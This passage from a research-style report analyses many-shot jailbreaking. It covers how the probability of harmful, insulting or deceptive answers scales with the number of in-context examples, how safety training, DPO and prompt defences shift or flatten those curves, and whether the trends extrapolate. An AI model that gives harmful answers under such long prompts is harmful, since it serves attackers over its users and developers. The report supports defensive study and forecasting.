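Even a clear trend in the exponent may not continue. Repeated attempts at the same problem illustrate the risk, although they involve no added shots. Schaeffer and colleagues list exponents of 0.194, 0.280 and 0.286 for Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. If the exponent rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, the first two values would imply about 0.38 for the third model, about a third more than the measured 0.286.

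Very small models may not learn from in-context examples. When Arora and colleagues trained transformers on artificial data, only those with three or more layers learned from the examples. A developer who had only the one- and two-layer models would have seen flat curves and could not have used them to predict the curves of the larger models.

Their experiments also show that differences between model sizes can partly reflect how well trained the models are. When Arora and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, the small ones were left undertrained. When they instead gave every model about the same amount of computation, the small ones trained for longer, and the gap in loss on new text between the 3-layer and 16-layer models fell from 0.050 to 0.011. They concluded that the equal-step comparison had overstated the effects of size. A developer who extends a trend across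 sizes therefore has to train the smaller models as thoroughly as the planned one.

The quality of the fit varied between real models too. With the Bayesian formula, the average NRMSE was 0.07 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.09 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.29 for Gemma 2B. These differences are far larger than those between formulas, so a formula that fits one model closely may fit another poorly.

### Safety training in the original study

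Anil and colleagues also measured how a single model's curves change during two kinds of training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce chosen answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and a scoring system rewards the better ones.

They first followed ordinary training of both kinds, measuring the curves for insulting replies at several points. For reinforcement learning they also measured the curves for deception. The intercept rose as training went on, but the exponent did not fall. (One caption says that training lowered the intercept. It also says that the behaviour became less likely, which means a higher NLL, so this is probably a slip.)

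Next they trained models specifically to resist many-shot jailbreaking. Their supervised training set contained prompts with 1 to 10 shots. The example questions and answers could be harmful or harmless, but the final answer was always harmless. They trained on up to about 1.07 billion tokens and tested prompts with up to 30 shots. The intercept for harmful answers rose again, while the exponent stayed about the same.

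Targeted reinforcement learning had the same result. It also used prompts of up to 10 shots, on a smaller model that the April 2024 version calls Claude Instant. Anil and colleagues saw no significant change in the floor after any of this training.

If this pattern were general, a developer could forecast a retrained model's curve by keeping the old exponent and measuring the model once with a short prompt to find the new intercept. But the evidence for an unchanged exponent is again mostly visual. In the supervised test, the plotted NLLs lie between about 250 and 310. A curve that fell across that whole range in 30 shots would have an exponent of only about 0.06, and a drop to 0.05 after training would be hard to see on the plot.

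It is also unclear how much of the increase in the intercept comes from the behaviour becoming less likely. The test answers were fixed in advance, so their NLL rises whenever the model's style moves away from theirs. The NLL of harmless answers also rose during targeted reinforcement learning, which Anil and colleagues attribute to a growing difference between the model's own answers and the test answers. The same difference could explain part of the rise for harmful answers.

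They ruled out one other explanation. Reinforcement learning can make a model's probabilities more extreme, which would raise the NLL of any unusual answer. They corrected for this by adjusting the temperature, a setting that controls how even the probabilities are. The best temperature lowered the intercept by much less than it had risen during training.

### How much a higher intercept helps

If the floor is zero, multiplying C by k multiplies the number of shots needed by k^(1/α), just as it does when the prompt layout changes.

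| Increase in C | Shots needed if α is 0.5 | Shots needed if α is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times as many | 2.6 times as many |
| 50% | 2.3 times as many | 58 times as many |
| 100% | 4 times as many | 1,024 times as many |

Suppose a behaviour becomes common at 256 shots of 340 tokens each, or about 87,000 tokens. If training doubles C and α is 0.5, the prompt has to grow to about 350,000 tokens to have the same effect, which still fits in a million-token window. If α is 0.1, it has to grow to about 89 million tokens, more than any current leading model can accept. The training is therefore a practical defence when α is 0.1 but only a temporary obstacle when α is 0.5. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a higher intercept may be enough to protect a model with a limited window, but doubt that it is a long-term solution.

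The factor of 1,024 holds only if the exponent is accurate and the floor is near zero. With an α of 0.12, the factor is only about 320. A floor near zero is unlikely for long answers.

The benefit also depends on which formula is right. Suppose training lowers a behaviour's initial log-odds from −3 to −6, which cuts its probability from about 5% to 0.25%. Before training, the behaviour becomes more likely than not at 16 shots. The table shows how many shots this takes after training, if training changes only the starting point. For logarithmic growth, the starting point is the log-odds at one shot.

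| How the log-odds grow | Shots needed before training | Shots needed after training |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to n | 16 | 32 |
| In proportion to √n | 16 | 64 |
| In proportion to ln n | 16 | 256 |

The first row corresponds to the Bayesian formula of Arora and colleagues, and the last row corresponds to a curve that eventually follows a power law. A developer who assumed the last row when the first was true would expect the defence to work for up to 256 shots, but it would fail at 32.

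### Training that changes more than the starting point

Arora and colleagues fitted the Bayesian formula to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and to the Instruct version, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The Instruct model had a lower initial probability for harmful answers and for the three unwanted personality traits, but with enough examples, the estimated probability of the unwanted task approached its maximum in both models. The researchers conclude that this kind of training changes the initial probability a model gives a task but not what it has learned about the task.

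This agrees with the finding that training mainly raises the intercept. However, part of the conclusion follows from the Bayesian formula, which makes the target task almost certain given enough examples, whatever its initial probability. The fit can show that this happens within the tested 8,000-token prompts, but not that it must happen in a real model. The formula also described the harmful requests poorly.

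The measured probabilities suggest that the two models differ in more than their starting points. The Instruct model generally learned better from the examples, except on harmful requests, and the base model got worse in long prompts. A developer who fitted a curve to the base model and changed only its starting point would have missed both differences.

Arora and colleagues fine-tuned the artificial models on text from one of the five sources, which made the other four the "unwanted" ones. Beyond a certain amount of training, the initial probability shifted abruptly to the favoured source. Larger models needed more training before this shift. So a developer who applies the same safety training to a larger successor may get a smaller increase in the intercept, and measurements from early in training may not predict the later jump.

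They also tried direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of texts to make the preferred one more likely relative to the other. DPO changed the probabilities the models gave to symbols from every source, and made even text from the favoured source less likely. As DPO continued, all the formulas fitted worse. This table gives the average NRMSE for fits to complete curves.

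| Formula | Before further training | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.085 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.069 | 0.084 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.070 | 0.085 |

Some of this increase may come from the measure, because low average probabilities inflate the NRMSE and the training was meant to lower them for four of the five sources. Among the models trained for equal numbers of steps, DPO raised the NRMSE of every formula above 27,000, probably because some average probabilities had fallen almost to zero. But Arora and colleagues also describe a change in the shape of the curves, and if the shape changes, refitting C, α and K will not make the old formula reliable.

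These models are small and trained on artificial symbols, so DPO on a large assistant may behave differently. Even so, a developer has less reason to expect the old formula to fit after changing the training method than after repeating the same method with more data.

### Defences that flattened the curve

Ackerman and Panickssery found that fine-tuning can change the slope as well as the intercept. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 examples. Some were long prompts full of unwanted behaviour, followed by an appropriate final answer. Others were ordinary conversations and number-sequence tasks, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

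The table shows the slope of the retrained model's curve on log axes, and how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged the responses to the longest prompts appropriate. A negative slope means the unwanted answer becomes more likely as shots are added. The longest prompts had 48 shots, except in the third set, where they had 28.

| Test set | Slope after retraining | Appropriate before retraining | Appropriate after retraining |
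|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | −0.011 | 56% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | +0.010 | 71% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | +0.002 | 79% | 96% |
| Insulting replies | +0.001 | 4% | 100% |

On three of the four sets, extra shots no longer made the unwanted answers more likely. The second and third sets came from collections not used in training, so the effect was not limited to familiar questions. Anil and colleagues had worried that a defence might damage in-context learning in general, because the same mechanism could be behind both in-context learning and the effect of extra shots on unwanted answers. But in this test, on one small model, the retrained version did as well as the original on a harmless task that it could learn only from examples.

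Ackerman and Panickssery suggest that their result differs from Anil and colleagues' 2024 result because their training examples covered more than one prompt format. The range of lengths may also matter. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with 8 to 65 shots for insults and 8 to 49 for harmful requests, and their tests stayed within those lengths, stopping at 48. Anil and colleagues trained on up to 10 shots and tested up to 30. But length can't easily explain the whole difference, because the 2024 curves also kept their slope at the shot counts covered in training. The two studies also used different models and training data.

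The flattened slopes show that an exponent fitted before the training can be badly wrong afterwards, but they don't show that the new slope continues beyond 48 shots. A model could learn to resist prompts of the lengths it was trained on and still respond to longer ones. The curve would then be flat at first and fall later, and a straight line fitted to the flat part would not predict the fall.

Other defences change the prompt instead of the weights. Anil and colleagues placed a warning before and after the user's text, which cut the rate of harmful responses from 61% to 2% at 205 shots. Putting examples of refusals at the start of the prompt reduced it only to 54%.

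In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) added one fixed example of a refusal after the final question and measured success rates with 32 to 256 shots.

| Model | Highest success rate without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 63.5% | at most about 4.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 39.5% | at most about 3.5% |
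| DeepSeek-V3 | 12.1% | at most about 2.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.7% | at most about 2.1% |

The shot counts behind some of these figures are uncertain. Chen and colleagues give 63.5% as Llama's result at 32 shots in one place and at 64 shots in another. They list 39.5% as Qwen's result at 32 shots in their main table, but elsewhere they describe its rate as rising from 22% to 39.5% as shots are added. The low rates with the defence are consistent throughout.

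The success rate did not clearly rise over an eightfold increase in shots, which is encouraging. However, Chen and colleagues did not measure NLL or fit an exponent, so their results don't show whether the defence flattened the curve or only shifted it. A success rate can stay low while the NLL falls steadily, as happened with Claude 2.0 up to 8 shots.

Their explanation doesn't settle this either. They treat each harmful example as a small training update and the refusal as an update in the opposite direction, which they argue is unusually large. If these updates simply added up, a single refusal should have less influence as the number of harmful examples grows, and its position shouldn't matter. But on Llama with 32 shots, the success rate was 58% with the refusal at the start of the prompt, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Without a better account of why the defence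 works, there is little basis for predicting its effect at 3,000 shots.

### Longer windows in training

A successor often has a longer context window too. When OpenAI raised the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, the product allowed longer prompts, but the model stayed the same. Training a new model on longer texts changes the weights, which can also affect how the model handles short prompts.

In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) trained models with 20 million to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens from long books. They varied the length of the training window but kept the data and the number of tokens the same. Performance on language-understanding tests and multiple-choice questions peaked with windows of about 2,048 tokens and declined with longer ones. Prediction of ordinary text was best at about 8,192 tokens. The pattern was the same at all four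 model sizes. The test prompts contained no worked examples, so these results concern the start of a shot-count curve.

They suggest that a model with plenty of useful text in its context has less need to store the same information in its weights. To test this, they fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each preceded by eight documents. When more of the training documents were relevant, the models did better on new questions with helpful documents, but worse on those with misleading documents or none.

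In a smaller experiment that relates more directly to the number of in-context examples, Uzunoglu and colleagues trained tiny models on simple rules, using different numbers of worked examples per prompt. They then tested the models with examples that consistently followed a wrong rule. For operations on bits and strings, models trained with more examples per prompt followed the wrong rule more often. For arithmetic modulo 10, the number of examples per prompt in training made no difference.

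These results suggest that a model trained with a longer window might respond more strongly to shots, perhaps with a larger exponent. But the experiment tested each tiny model only with the number of examples used in its training, so it doesn't give a shot-count curve for any of them. The effect also varied between tasks, and all the models trained from scratch were far smaller than current assistants.

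Some evidence comes from larger models. The long-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and the open model OLMo 3 scored lower than the short-window versions, both with a few examples and with none. The long-window versions had additional training, so the window may not be the only cause. Whatever the cause, a curve measured on the short-window version would give the wrong starting score for the long-window one.

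### Current models

None of these studies gives an exponent for a model released in 2025 or 2026. The fitted exponents come from 2023 and 2024 models such as Claude 2.0 and Llama 3.1. Chen and colleagues tested newer models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, but report only success rates. With 32 shots and no added defence, about 10% of harmful requests succeeded on both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, compared with 63.5% on Llama 3.1 8B. Anyone using the older exponents to make a forecast for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would have to assume that they still hold after several generations of changes in size, training method and window length.

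Outsiders often can't measure new exponents, because many developers don't reveal the probabilities needed to calculate NLL. For reasoning models, the probability of an answer placed directly after the question also may not reflect what users see, because these models normally write out their reasoning first. Success rates avoid both problems, but they provide little information while the behaviour is rare.

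### Checking a new model against the old curve

A few measurements of the new model can show which constants have changed. Suppose the old model's curve was 4n^(−0.5), which gives NLLs of 2.0 at 4 shots and 0.5 at 64. The table shows three possible results for the new model.

| Change in the new model | NLL at 4 shots | NLL at 64 shots | Shots needed for an NLL of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept doubles | 4.0 | 1.0 | 25,600 |
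| Exponent halves | 2.8 | 1.4 | 41 million |
| Floor rises from 0 to 0.2 | 2.2 | 0.7 | never |

If only the intercept has changed, the new NLL is the same multiple of the old one at every number of shots. If only the floor has changed, the two NLLs differ by the same amount at every number of shots. If the exponent has changed, their ratio grows or shrinks as shots are added. The comparison is most precise when both models get the same examples and final questions, because an unusually hard question then affects both curves.

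Two shot counts are not enough to tell whether the curve has a floor. A power law with no floor also fits the NLLs of 2.2 and 0.7 exactly, with an exponent of 0.41, and it reaches an NLL of 0.05 at about 38,000 shots. The two curves differ at 1,024 shots, where the one with a floor of 0.2 gives an NLL of 0.33 and the one without gives 0.22.
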